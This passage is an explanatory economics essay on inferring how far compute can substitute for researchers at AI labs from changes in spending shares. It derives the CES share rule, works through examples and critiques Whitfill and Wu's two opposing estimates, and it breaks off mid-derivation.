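# Inferring how far compute can replace researchers from shifts in AI lab spending shares

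## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, make research progress mainly through researchers, who think of ways to improve the models, and computing power, which they use to test those ideas. How far one can replace the other is an open question. A lab with twice as many researchers might need fewer chips for the same progress, or the extra researchers might sit waiting for chips to come free. Economists have long estimated this kind of substitution by looking at how a business divides its spending between two inputs when one becomes cheaper. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first such estimate for AI labs, using figures for four companies from 2014 to 2024, when the price of computing fell steeply relative to researchers' pay.

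### How a lab does research

Researchers at an AI lab form a hypothesis, test it with an experiment, and use the result to decide what to try next. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn more from the same text in a different order. She writes code to test the idea, trains one model with the old order and another with the new one, and compares them. Eight researchers at companies, nonprofits and universities described a similar process to Owen (2024) in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Forming hypotheses and planning seemed to take them relatively little time. Coding and debugging took longer, and remained a core part of the job even for senior people who managed others.

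Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a more detailed breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is named after a US database of occupations. The paper splits the research workflow of a leading lab into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Many of these tasks involve machines as much as ideas, such as watching a training run for signs of trouble or keeping a large cluster of chips working and in use. "Researchers" is therefore shorthand for scientists and engineers.

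Researchers at an AI lab can usually think of more experiments than the lab's chips can run. Core Memory's podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) features Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. His job includes ranking about 300 projects in a lab of about 500 people and helping to decide which projects get computing power.

### Three uses of compute

"Compute" means computing power, which AI labs use for three different purposes. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas. A final training run produces the model the lab releases. Inference serves customers by running the finished model each time someone sends a request. In discussions of AI progress, "compute" most often refers to training, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes, but experiment compute is the input researchers work with day to day.

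It is also the larger part of what labs spend on research and development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models made up only 9.6% of that $5 billion. The paper found that final runs were also a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%).

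The compute left after subtracting the final runs includes experiments, but also generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. The companies' own labels don't settle how much of it counts as experiment compute. The press reports behind the OpenAI figure listed $3 billion for "training" and $1 billion for "research", with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute for 2024. It then merged the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them.

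The distinction matters because each kind of spending grows for different reasons. A lab spends more on serving customers when its product sells well. If an analyst counted that spending as research, a year of strong sales would lower the share going to researchers, and the analyst might conclude that compute was replacing them even though the research had not changed. Final training runs create a similar problem because their size depends on how large a model the lab has decided to release.

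### Prices, shares and the rule

A production function is a rule that gives the output from any combination of inputs. A bakery's production function gives the number of loaves it can bake in a day with three bakers and two ovens, or with two bakers and three ovens. For an AI lab, the inputs are researchers and experiment compute, and the output is research progress, such as training methods that reach the same result with less computation.

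An input price is what a business pays for one unit of an input, such as an hour of a baker's time or a day's rent on an oven. For an AI lab, the units might be an hour of a researcher's time and an hour on a chip. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI assumes a price of roughly $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI in 2024. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, valued the time of skilled volunteers in a public programming contest at $150 an hour. At those prices, an hour of a person's time costs as much as 75 hours on a chip. This ratio is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different years and $150 is not a leading lab's pay scale. The method needs a relative price of this kind, the cost of researcher time divided by the cost of compute. It rises when chips get cheaper, when the same money rents a faster chip, or when researchers' pay goes up.

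A spending share is the fraction of a budget that goes to one item. The researcher share is a lab's spending on researchers divided by its combined spending on researchers and experiment compute. Some calculations are easier with the spending ratio, which is researcher spending divided by experiment compute spending. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first three quarters of 2025, so staff took about 25% of the total for the two. Staff took about 28% at Z.ai in the first half of that year. These percentages are only rough guides to the researcher share, because not all staff are researchers and R&D compute includes final training runs.

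How a spending share changes after a price change is evidence of whether compute can replace researchers, but the share's level is not. Two ordinary businesses illustrate why.

Drivers and cars are complements for a taxi firm, which needs one driver for each car on the road. Suppose the firm spends $60,000 a month on drivers and $40,000 on leasing cars, and the leasing price halves. Extra cars can't replace drivers, so the firm leases as many cars as before to run the same service. Its bill for cars drops to $20,000, and the drivers' share of spending rises from 60% to 75%.

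A contractor who digs trenches can change his mix of labour and machines more easily, because an excavator can do much of what labourers do with shovels. Suppose he also spends $60,000 on labourers and $40,000 on renting machines, and the rental price halves. He might now dig the same length of trench by renting two and a half times as many machine-hours, for $50,000, and spending only $20,000 on labour. That comes to $70,000, against $80,000 if he had kept the old mix. Because labourers and excavators are substitutes, the labourers' share of his spending falls from 60% to about 29%.

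The same logic applies to AI labs. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers and nothing else changes, a rising researcher share of spending suggests that researchers and compute are complements, and a falling share suggests that they are substitutes. The test depends only on how spending is divided between the two. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That increase alone doesn't show that compute is replacing researchers, because one would also need to know how much of the money went to experiments and how spending on researchers changed over the same period.

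Economists measure the strength of this response with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to researchers that a cost-minimising lab chooses when the price of researchers relative to compute rises by 1%. The taxi firm did not change its ratio of cars to drivers, so its σ is zero. The contractor's σ is close to 3. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At 1, the ratio of inputs changes by the same percentage as their relative price, so the spending shares don't change. A lab with a σ of 0.5 would still replace some research labour with compute when compute became cheaper, but too little to stop the researcher share of spending from rising.

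It is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research is above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu give an argument for each side. More labour can substitute for more experiments, because people with time to think can choose and design their experiments better. But researchers eventually have to test their ideas, and some tests need a great deal of compute. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* seem to have given weight to both arguments. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even if intellectual labour became abundant, but they also thought that more labour could yield significantly more insight from the same compute, partly through experiments at smaller scales.

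### Why σ matters, and why look for it in budgets

Interest in σ comes mostly from a forecast about AI. If AI systems learn to do the work of AI researchers, a lab could multiply its research labour many times while its stock of chips stayed roughly the same. Some people expect this to set off a software intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress from better algorithms alone. If labour and compute are substitutes, the added AI labour could keep speeding up research with the hardware fixed. If they are complements, the AI researchers would increasingly lack the compute to run experiments, and the gains would shrink. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this shortage of compute among the strongest objections to the forecast, but ultimately does not find it convincing.

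Budgets provide only indirect evidence on this question. A direct test would give some research teams more people and others more chips, then compare their progress, but nobody has a good measure of progress. METR reviewed the available evidence on how much AI tools speed up AI research and found every kind inadequate. For instance, Anthropic reported that one of its models had increased the number of lines of code its staff merged by a factor of eight, but more code does not clearly mean more research. Self-reported productivity gains ranged from about twofold to about fourfold, and the studies that reported them included caveats.

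METR got further by choosing a problem where progress is unusually easy to measure. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so progress means a shorter training time. METR used interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's ratings of past entries to estimate that each 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Most research at a leading lab has no such simple measure, and a lab may learn the value of a new training method only after spending millions of dollars on trying it at full scale.

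Public filings record how much some AI labs spend. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic's filing for its own listing showed compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Companies must answer to regulators for such totals, but the totals do not show how much went to experiments.

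Spending can stand in for research output because managers presumably know how much progress another dollar of compute or researchers would bring. A lab that wants the most research for its money will keep moving funds between researchers and compute until the last dollar spent on each brings the same progress. When compute becomes cheaper, that balance is upset, and the size of the shift that restores it depends on how easily compute can replace researchers. An outsider who sees the prices and the shift can therefore infer σ without measuring research output. This inference depends on the assumption that managers understand the trade-off and are free to act on it.

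### From the rule to an estimate

Getting from a lab's accounts to a value of σ takes seven steps.

1. Derive the rule. The usual starting point is a CES production function, a formula for output from two inputs in which σ is the same at every input ratio. It turns the taxi and trench examples into an exact relation between prices and shares.
2. Choose the unit of compute. Labs pay for calculations, but researchers may care more about the number of frontier experiments they can run, meaning experiments whose required compute grows in proportion to the largest training runs of the day. Calculations have become much cheaper while frontier experiments have become more expensive, so this choice can reverse the answer.
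3. Allow for input-specific productivity changes, which make one input more productive per unit. AI tools that let a researcher do more in an hour are an example, and they can move the researcher share even if no price has changed.
4. Check that budgets respond to prices. When chips are scarce, a lab may be unable to buy as many as it wants at the going rate. One more unit of compute is then worth more to the lab than it costs, and this higher value, the shadow price, is what guides the lab's decisions.
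5. Collect the data: prices and quantities of both inputs, for the same labs in the same years, with experiment compute separate from final training runs and from service to customers.
6. Estimate σ, with a margin of error that reflects the guesswork in the data as well as the small number of labs.
7. Interpret the result. An estimate from years when human beings did nearly all the research has to stretch a long way to cover a lab with vastly more AI researchers and the same chips.

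## From cheaper compute to a change in spending shares

The rule linking prices to spending shares came out of a question about whole economies. In *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) asked how the split of a country's income between labour and capital changes when one of them becomes more plentiful. More capital makes each machine earn less, so capital's share of income could rise or fall. Hicks found that the outcome depends on how easily capital can replace labour, and he defined the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure this. An input that becomes more plentiful takes a larger share of income if σ is above 1 and a smaller share if σ is below 1.

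Joan Robinson independently developed the same concept in 1933. *The Elasticity of Substitution*, a page on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, quotes her remark that diminishing returns to an input amount to a limit on how far it can replace other inputs. If each additional chip adds less to the work of a fixed team than the one before, there is a limit to how far chips can replace researchers.

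σ is much easier to estimate with a specific production function. Until 1961, the best known was the Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is always 1, so spending shares stay the same whatever happens to prices. That year Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, as Biddle recounts in *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020). Growiec and Muck describe it as probably the most popular framework in which shares can change.

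In Hicks's economy, the amounts of labour and capital are fixed, and wages and profits adjust to them. A lab instead pays the going rate for chips and researchers and adjusts how many of each it uses. The same σ applies in both cases.

### The lab's problem

Let K be the experiment compute that a lab uses in a year, and L the researcher time. The CES function combines them into F, a measure of effective research effort:

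F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much compute contributes relative to researchers. The exponent ρ depends only on σ and determines how well more of one input makes up for less of the other. As σ approaches zero, the inputs become useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. When σ is extremely large, the function is close to a weighted sum, so a given amount of compute always replaces about the same number of researcher hours. When σ is exactly 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1 − γ), replaces it.

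Doubling both inputs doubles F, whatever the value of σ. This property, called constant returns to scale, means that the cheapest mix of researchers and compute depends on their prices and not on the size of the lab.

F measures effort rather than progress. The same effort may bring less progress over time if good ideas get harder to find, but that doesn't change the cheapest way to buy the effort. Whitfill and Wu therefore split a lab's decision in two. The lab decides how much research effort it wants, along with how much compute to use for final training runs and for customers. It then buys that research effort as cheaply as it can. Only the second decision is needed to find σ:

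minimise wL + rK, subject to F(K, L) = the chosen level of effort

Here w is the cost of a unit of researcher time and r is the cost of a unit of experiment compute.

### Deriving the share rule

The derivation starts from the marginal product of each input, which is the extra effort that one more unit brings. For the CES function, calculus gives:

marginal product of compute = γ(F/K)^(1/σ)

marginal product of researchers = (1 − γ)(F/L)^(1/σ)

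A lab that has minimised its costs gets the same extra effort from the last dollar it spends on either input. A dollar buys 1/r units of compute or 1/w units of researcher time. Dividing each marginal product by the input's price, setting the results equal and rearranging gives:

[(1 − γ)/γ] × (K/L)^(1/σ) = w/r

The left side is the amount of compute that would make up for losing one unit of researcher time, and the right side is the amount that costs as much as that unit. If the left side were smaller, the lab could save money by replacing some researchers with compute.

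The next step is to isolate K/L and take logarithms, which turn proportional changes into differences:

ln(K/L) = σ ln[γ/(1 − γ)] + σ ln(w/r)

The first term on the right is a constant because it contains no prices or quantities. The second term means that when the relative price w/r rises by 1%, the lab uses about σ% more compute per researcher, which is the definition of σ. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ as the slope of ln(K/L) against ln(w/r) across labs and years.

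Getting from quantities to spending takes one more step. The spending ratio, wL/rK, is the relative price w/r divided by K/L. Division becomes subtraction in logarithms, so:

ln(wL/rK) = ln(w/r) − ln(K/L) = constant + (1 − σ) ln(w/r)

The term (1 − σ) combines two effects of cheaper compute. The 1 is the direct effect of the lower price. If the lab kept the same mix of inputs, researchers would take up a larger share of the budget. The −σ is the effect of the lab responding by using more compute per researcher. This response is smaller than the direct effect when σ is below 1 and larger when σ is above 1.

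An analyst who compares two dates can drop the constant, as long as it has not changed in between:

change in ln(wL/rK) = (1 − σ) × change in ln(w/r)

Solving for σ gives the formula for estimating it:

σ = 1 − [change in ln(wL/rK)] ÷ [change in ln(w/r)]

The taxi firm and the trench contractor provide a quick check of the formula. Both started with a spending ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and the relative price of labour doubled for both. The taxi firm's ratio doubled to 3, so its σ is 1 − ln(2)/ln(2), or zero. The contractor's ratio fell to 20/50, or 0.4, which gives a σ of 2.9.

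### What happens when the price of compute halves

Suppose a lab spends $700 million a year on researchers and $1 billion on experiment compute. These figures are illustrative, although the second matches press reports of OpenAI's spending on research compute. The spending ratio is 0.7. The researcher share is this ratio divided by one plus the ratio, so it is 0.7/1.7, or 41%.

The price of compute then halves while wages stay the same, so the relative price doubles. The spending ratio becomes 0.7 × 2^(1 − σ). The table gives the results for four values of σ. The last two columns are for a lab that keeps its total budget of $1,700 million, but the share does not depend on the budget.

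| σ | Compute per researcher | New spending ratio | New researcher share | Spending on researchers | Spending on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 1.40 | 58% | $992 million | $708 million |
| 0.5 | up 41% | 0.99 | 50% | $846 million | $854 million |
| 1 | doubled | 0.70 | 41% | $700 million | $1,000 million |
| 2 | quadrupled | 0.35 | 26% | $441 million | $1,259 million |

If σ is zero, the lab keeps the same amount of compute per researcher when chips get cheaper. It spends the savings on more of both, hiring 42% more researchers. If σ is 2, the lab shifts so far towards compute that its spending on researchers falls by more than a third.

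### Working backwards from a share to σ

An outsider can see the shares but not σ, so must infer σ from the shares. Suppose the same lab's researcher share is 46% after the price of compute has halved. The ratio of researcher to compute spending is then 0.46/0.54, or 0.852, up from 0.7. The logarithm of that ratio has risen by ln(0.852/0.7), or 0.196, and the logarithm of the price of researchers relative to compute has risen by ln(2), or 0.693. So σ is 1 − 0.196/0.693, or about 0.72, and the inputs are complements. If the share had instead fallen to 35%, the same calculation would give a σ of about 1.38.

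The formula requires the spending ratio, not the share. In the table, the share rises from 41% to 58% when σ is zero, but putting those two shares straight into the formula would give a σ of about 0.5.

Some shares are impossible under the model. In this example, the researcher share can't rise above 58%, the level it would reach if the lab didn't change its mix of inputs at all. A share of 65% would give a σ of −0.41, which no cost-minimising lab could have. The analyst would have to conclude that something other than the price of compute had changed, or that the data were wrong.

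Small price changes give poor estimates of σ. Suppose the true σ is 1, so the share should stay at 41%, but an accounting error makes it look one percentage point higher. If the price of compute has halved, the error lowers the estimate of σ by only 0.06. If the relative price has risen by 10%, the same error lowers it by 0.43. The steep fall in the price of compute therefore makes σ easier to measure at AI labs.

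The estimate also depends on how long the lab has had to adjust. *The Theory of Wages* describes three kinds of substitution. Production can shift towards goods that use more of the cheaper input, businesses can adopt known methods that were not profitable before, and people can invent new methods. When compute gets cheaper, an AI lab might similarly favour projects that need a lot of computing, then let software try thousands of settings that a researcher would once have chosen by judgement, and eventually develop new ways of doing research with less human attention. The first two changes might show up in next year's budget, but the third could take much longer. An estimate based on one year may therefore be lower than one based on ten.

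With only two dates, the formula fits any change in prices and shares perfectly unless it gives a negative σ, whether or not the price change caused the change in spending. Robinson came to have a related worry about explaining the distribution of national income this way. According to Menon's *Income Distribution and the Elasticity of Substitution*, she eventually dismissed mainstream theories of distribution as tautological, and thought that relying on a single parameter drew attention away from investment and institutions. Data from more labs and years helps, because a single σ then has to fit many changes at once.

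### When compute becomes dearer, or the lab grows

The usual reading of the share applies only when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, and it reverses when compute becomes more expensive. Suppose the price of compute doubles for the lab in the example. The researcher share falls from 41% to 26% if σ is zero and to 33% if σ is 0.5. It stays at 41% if σ is 1 and rises to 58% if σ is 2. In this case, a falling researcher share indicates complements, because the lab has to keep buying expensive compute for its researchers to use.

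The first step is therefore to establish whether compute became cheaper or more expensive relative to researchers. A fall in chip prices isn't enough to show this. If the price of compute fell by 10% while researchers' pay fell by 20%, compute would have become more expensive relative to researchers.

The researcher share of spending can also fall while a lab hires more researchers and raises their pay. Suppose the $700 million pays for 700 researchers at $1 million each. A few years later the lab has 50% more researchers (1,050) and pays each of them 20% more ($1.2 million), for a total of $1,260 million. The price of compute has halved, and the lab now spends $3,600 million on it. The researchers' share of spending has fallen from 41% to 26%.

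In this case, the price of researchers relative to compute has risen by a factor of 2.4, because pay went up while the price of compute halved. The ratio of spending on researchers to spending on compute has fallen from 0.7 to 0.35. The formula gives a σ of about 1.8, so researchers and compute are substitutes even though the lab is hiring quickly. The lab bought more of both because it wanted far more research than before, but it also substituted compute for researchers, and compute per researcher is now 4.8 times what it was.

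### Why bottlenecks are symmetric

In the CES function, if σ is below 1 and one input stays fixed while the other grows without limit, research effort approaches a ceiling. The fixed input can then be called a bottleneck in a more precise sense than the common one, which covers anything that slows research down.

The lab in the example shows how this works. Choose units so that it starts with one unit of compute, one unit of researcher time and one unit of effort. Its spending shares then give a γ of 0.59, which is compute's share of the budget. If σ is 0.5, the CES function simplifies to:

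F = 1 ÷ (0.59/K + 0.41/L)

If the lab gets ten times as much compute and no more researchers, its effort rises to 2.1 times the original level. A hundred times as much compute raises it to 2.4 times. No amount can raise it above about 2.43 times, because the 0.41/L term, which represents the shortage of researchers, stays the same as K grows.

Now suppose that researcher time becomes plentiful instead, perhaps because AI systems can do the work. With compute fixed, ten times as much researcher time raises effort to 1.6 times the original level, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.69 times. Compute is now the bottleneck, because the 0.59/K term stays the same however much researcher time is added, which limits effort to 1.7 times the original level.

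Both ceilings exist because σ is below 1, and they differ because the inputs have different weights. In a CES function, if a shortage of researchers caps output when compute is plentiful, a shortage of compute also caps output when researchers are plentiful. Hicks noted the underlying symmetry in 1932: the elasticity of substitution of labour for capital is the same as that of capital for labour. HET Website proves this for any smooth production function with two inputs. Swapping the inputs inverts both ratios in the definition, which changes the sign of both logarithms and leaves σ unchanged.

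This symmetry makes the evidence from budgets easy to misread. If compute has been getting cheaper and researchers' share of spending has been rising, readers may conclude that labs have plenty of chips but too few people to use them well, and expect research to take off once AI systems can supply the labour.

That expectation is reasonable for the first small increase in labour. In a cost-minimising lab with constant returns, 1% more researcher time raises effort by 1% multiplied by the researcher share, or about 0.41% for the lab in the example. But if σ is 0.5, the gain shrinks as labour becomes plentiful. After a tenfold increase in researcher time with the same compute, another 1% raises effort by only about 0.07%. The evidence in today's budgets for a labour bottleneck is a σ below 1, which also implies a compute bottleneck after automation.

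The further σ is below 1, the tighter the bottleneck. With compute fixed, unlimited researcher time could raise this lab's effort to about 8.4 times its original level if σ is 0.8, but only 1.7 times if σ is 0.5. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. For example, at a σ of 2, a hundred times as much researcher time raises effort about 22-fold.

### The assumptions behind the rule

The derivation relies on these assumptions:

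- **Two inputs:** Researchers and experiment compute are the only inputs whose mix matters.
- **Uniform inputs:** One hour of researcher time is as good as another, and so is one unit of compute.
- **The right unit:** K measures compute in the unit that matters for research.
- **Constant elasticity:** σ is the same at every ratio of compute to researchers.
- **Constant returns:** Doubling both inputs doubles research effort.
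- **Stable productivity:** Neither input becomes more productive relative to the other between the two dates.
- **Cost minimisation:** The lab buys its research effort as cheaply as it can.
- **Market prices:** The lab can buy as much of each input as it wants at a price that its own purchases do not affect.
- **Full adjustment:** The lab has had time to change its mix of inputs in response to the new prices.
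- **Human labour:** AI systems do not yet do a significant part of the researchers' work.

The rule still works if some of these assumptions fail. If σ varies with the ratio of inputs, the formula gives the average σ over the range of relative prices the lab has faced. The rule also doesn't require constant returns, only that labs of different sizes would choose the same mix of inputs at the same prices.

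A third input can complicate the inference further if it affects how a lab divides its money between researchers and compute, as scarce data might. With three or more inputs, the elasticity of substitution has several definitions, and the same two inputs can be substitutes under one definition and complements under another. The two-input formula would still produce a number, but it would reflect the price and availability of data as well as how easily compute can replace researchers.

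## Choosing the unit of compute: how one dataset gave opposite answers

The formula for σ uses a price of compute, which depends on what counts as one unit. The price of a calculation fell between 2014 and 2024, but the price of a frontier experiment rose because the leading models grew faster than calculations became cheaper.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the same data using two units of compute. When they counted calculations, they got 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. When they counted frontier experiments, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would make them strong complements.

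### How they built the data

The dataset runs to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Each observation is one lab in one year. That makes 25 observations, although the main results use 27. Most of them come from DeepMind and OpenAI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the number of researchers using headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, which don't separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff. This could bias the estimate if the proportion of researchers changed over time, and it may well have changed between 2016, when OpenAI had no chatbot to sell, and 2024.

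The best pay data came from financial statements, which show total spending on staff at DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Dividing by headcount gives average pay. For the other labs and years, salaries were pieced together from job postings, visa data, news reports and pay websites. These figures target research scientists at one grade, level III, and assume that salary made up 40% of total compensation. The exact percentage doesn't affect the estimate of σ, but a change in it over time would.

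The study uses the rental price of chips as the price of compute. It matches each lab with its cloud provider and the chips the lab was probably using, such as Nvidia's A100 for OpenAI in 2022 and the H100 in 2024, then converts the hourly price into a price per calculation. The labs own many of their chips, but in a competitive market the cost of owning a chip should match the cost of renting it. The chip market is far from competitive because Nvidia dominates it, but the study cites evidence that ownership and rental costs give fairly similar prices.

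Experiment compute was the hardest to find. They started with training compute, adding up the figures in Epoch AI's database for all the notable models a lab trained in a year. If a lab released no major model that year, they carried over the previous year's figure. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they set experiment compute at one third of training compute for every lab and year.

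### Counting calculations

The first specification is the rule from the previous section, with compute measured in calculations:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

A regression finds the values of σ and the constant that best fit the data. Whitfill and Wu gave each lab its own constant, because one lab might always use more compute per researcher than another for reasons unrelated to prices. The estimate of σ then depends only on changes over time within each lab.

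The estimate of σ is 2.58. Its standard error, a measure of how far it might be off by chance, is 0.34 if the data are taken at face value. Because the data involve some guesswork, σ was also estimated repeatedly with random errors of a plausible size added to each variable. This raised the standard error to 0.66, which still leaves the estimate more than two standard errors above 1.

### Counting frontier experiments

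The second specification starts from the idea that bigger models need bigger experiments. Let T be the compute a lab uses for final training runs in a year. The number of frontier experiments it can run is:

E = xK/T

K/T is the number of full-size training runs that the lab's experiment compute would cover. The factor x reflects how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If a run at a thousandth of full size is a reliable guide, x is 1,000. A lab with as much experiment compute as training compute could then run 1,000 frontier experiments instead of one.

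Each frontier experiment uses T/x units of compute, so it costs:

p = rT/x

If the price of a calculation halves while final training runs grow eightfold, a frontier experiment costs four times as much. To apply the share rule to frontier experiments, replace K with E and r with p:

ln(E/L) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

Substituting the definitions of E and p, and moving the terms in T to the right, gives an equation in quantities that Whitfill and Wu had already collected:

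ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

As long as x doesn't change, it only affects the constant. The new term, (1 − σ) ln T, accounts for the extra compute that larger models need. If σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed number of frontier experiments, so compute per researcher has to rise in proportion to T. If σ is 1, the term disappears.

They added ln T to the regression and again used the coefficient on ln(w/r) to estimate σ. The estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data.

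### Why the same budgets give opposite readings

Changing the unit of compute doesn't change how much a lab spends on it. The price of a frontier experiment times the number of experiments is (rT/x) × (xK/T) = rK, which is the lab's spending on experiment compute. The two specifications therefore have the same researcher share and differ only in the price change.

In a comment on an early version of the study, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained why the choice of unit changes the answer. Calculations became cheaper while wages stayed roughly constant. If researchers and calculations were complements, labs would have spent a growing share of their research budgets on researchers. That share didn't grow, which suggests that the two are substitutes. Frontier experiments, however, became more expensive, and labs spent a growing share on compute. This suggests that researchers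 and frontier experiments are complements, since labs would then need to spend more of their budgets on compute to keep up the supply of experiments.

For example, suppose the price of a calculation halves, wages stay the same, final training runs grow eightfold, and the researcher share at the lab from the previous section falls from 41% to 33%.

| | Counting calculations | Counting frontier experiments |
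|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit of compute | halves | quadruples |
| Change in log of researchers' relative price | +0.69 | −1.39 |
| Change in log of spending ratio | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Implied σ | 1.49 | 0.76 |

The two answers have a fixed relationship. Write σ₁ for the value from calculations and σ₂ for the value from frontier experiments. Because both have to explain the same change in the spending ratio:

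(1 − σ₁) × change in ln(w/r) = (1 − σ₂) × [change in ln(w/r) − change in ln T]

When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, the first price change is positive. If final training runs grow by a larger factor than the relative price, the expression in square brackets is negative. One σ must then be above 1 and the other below 1, unless the researcher share has not changed. More precise figures for the same labs would not remove this disagreement.

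### How well the estimates hold up

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods, and the table shows the results. The standard errors in brackets allow for errors in the data, except in the last row.

| Version | Observations | σ, calculations | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
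| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They reran the analysis without 2024, in case AI systems had already begun to do some of the research, and again with only DeepMind, because its pay data were the best. Neither change affected the results much.

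Researchers might also have become better at using large amounts of compute, which would have raised both their pay and their use of compute without any substitution. The estimates in the last row guard against this by using only the part of the relative price that followed skilled wages in each lab's local labour market. Local wages should affect how a lab does research only by changing what it has to pay. This method, called instrumental variables, gave similar answers. For frontier experiments, though, the standard test of whether local wages predict the relative price strongly enough gave 9.9, just under the usual minimum of 10.

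Two of the checks weaken the case that researchers and calculations are substitutes. With data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, which is less than one standard error above 1, so the true value could easily be above or below 1. Consistent with this, Davidson noticed in their charts that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018. Much of the evidence for substitution therefore comes from the early years of DeepMind and OpenAI, when both were far smaller.

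The other check adjusts the price of compute for better algorithms, which get more out of each calculation, and gives a σ of 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but their main estimate of σ is above 1. The 0.89 estimate is also within one standard error of 1, so it doesn't establish that the inputs are complements either.

The estimates for frontier experiments look more stable. None is far above zero, and even the highest is more than two standard errors below 1. But they all assume that experiment compute is a third of training compute, and this assumption affects the second specification much more than the first.

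### What the one-third assumption does to the second estimate

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that they essentially assume a constant number of frontier experiments, and that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They don't derive how the assumption would affect σ. The derivation below is not from their paper, but it uses only their equation and assumption.

If K is always T/3, then E is always x/3. With an x of 1,000, every lab runs 333 frontier experiments a year, from DeepMind in 2014 to OpenAI in 2024. The left side of the regression becomes:

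ln(K/L) = ln T − ln 3 − ln L

But ln T is also on the right side of the regression, as a control. It fully accounts for the ln T on the left, and ln 3 is a constant, so headcount is the only thing left to explain. The coefficient on the relative price is therefore:

estimated σ = −b

where b is the percentage change in headcount that goes with a 1% rise in the relative price of researchers, comparing years with the same training compute. The estimate of −0.10 means that headcount was about 0.1% higher when the relative price was 1% higher. It contains no information about how much compute labs used for experiments.

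This also makes the second regression's close fit weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation in compute per researcher, against 86% for the first, but having training compute on both sides of the equation would produce a close fit even if the theory were wrong.

Headcount alone can give the right σ only if labs really do keep the number of frontier experiments constant when prices change. A cost-minimising lab would not, unless σ is zero. When frontier experiments become cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that wants the same research effort runs more experiments and employs fewer researchers. σ measures the two responses together, but the regression picks up only the fall in headcount. In a CES function, that part is:

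fall in headcount = compute's share of spending × σ

Compute is 59% of the example lab's spending, so the regression would give 0.59 if the true σ were 1 and about 0.29 if it were 0.5. The assumption therefore biases the estimate towards zero.

Growth can pull it further down, even below zero. Suppose that labs also expand their research when compute becomes cheaper, so that a 1% higher relative price goes with g% more research effort, at the same training compute. Then:

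estimated σ = 0.59 × true σ − g

If g were 0.69, a true σ of 1 would produce an estimate of −0.10. The actual g is unknown, and the control for training compute would remove some of the effect of growth. But these labs were certainly expanding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this dataset, headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024.

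That growth in headcount is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero. If researchers and frontier experiments were useful only in fixed proportions, and the number of experiments never changed, extra researchers would have had nothing to do. The regression can still produce a σ near zero because its training compute term can account for the growth. In the theory, however, the coefficients on ln(w/r) and ln T are σ and 1 − σ, so they should add to 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated the two separately and reported only the first.

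Requiring them to add up to 1 can change the answer a great deal. With a constant number of frontier experiments, the theory then implies:

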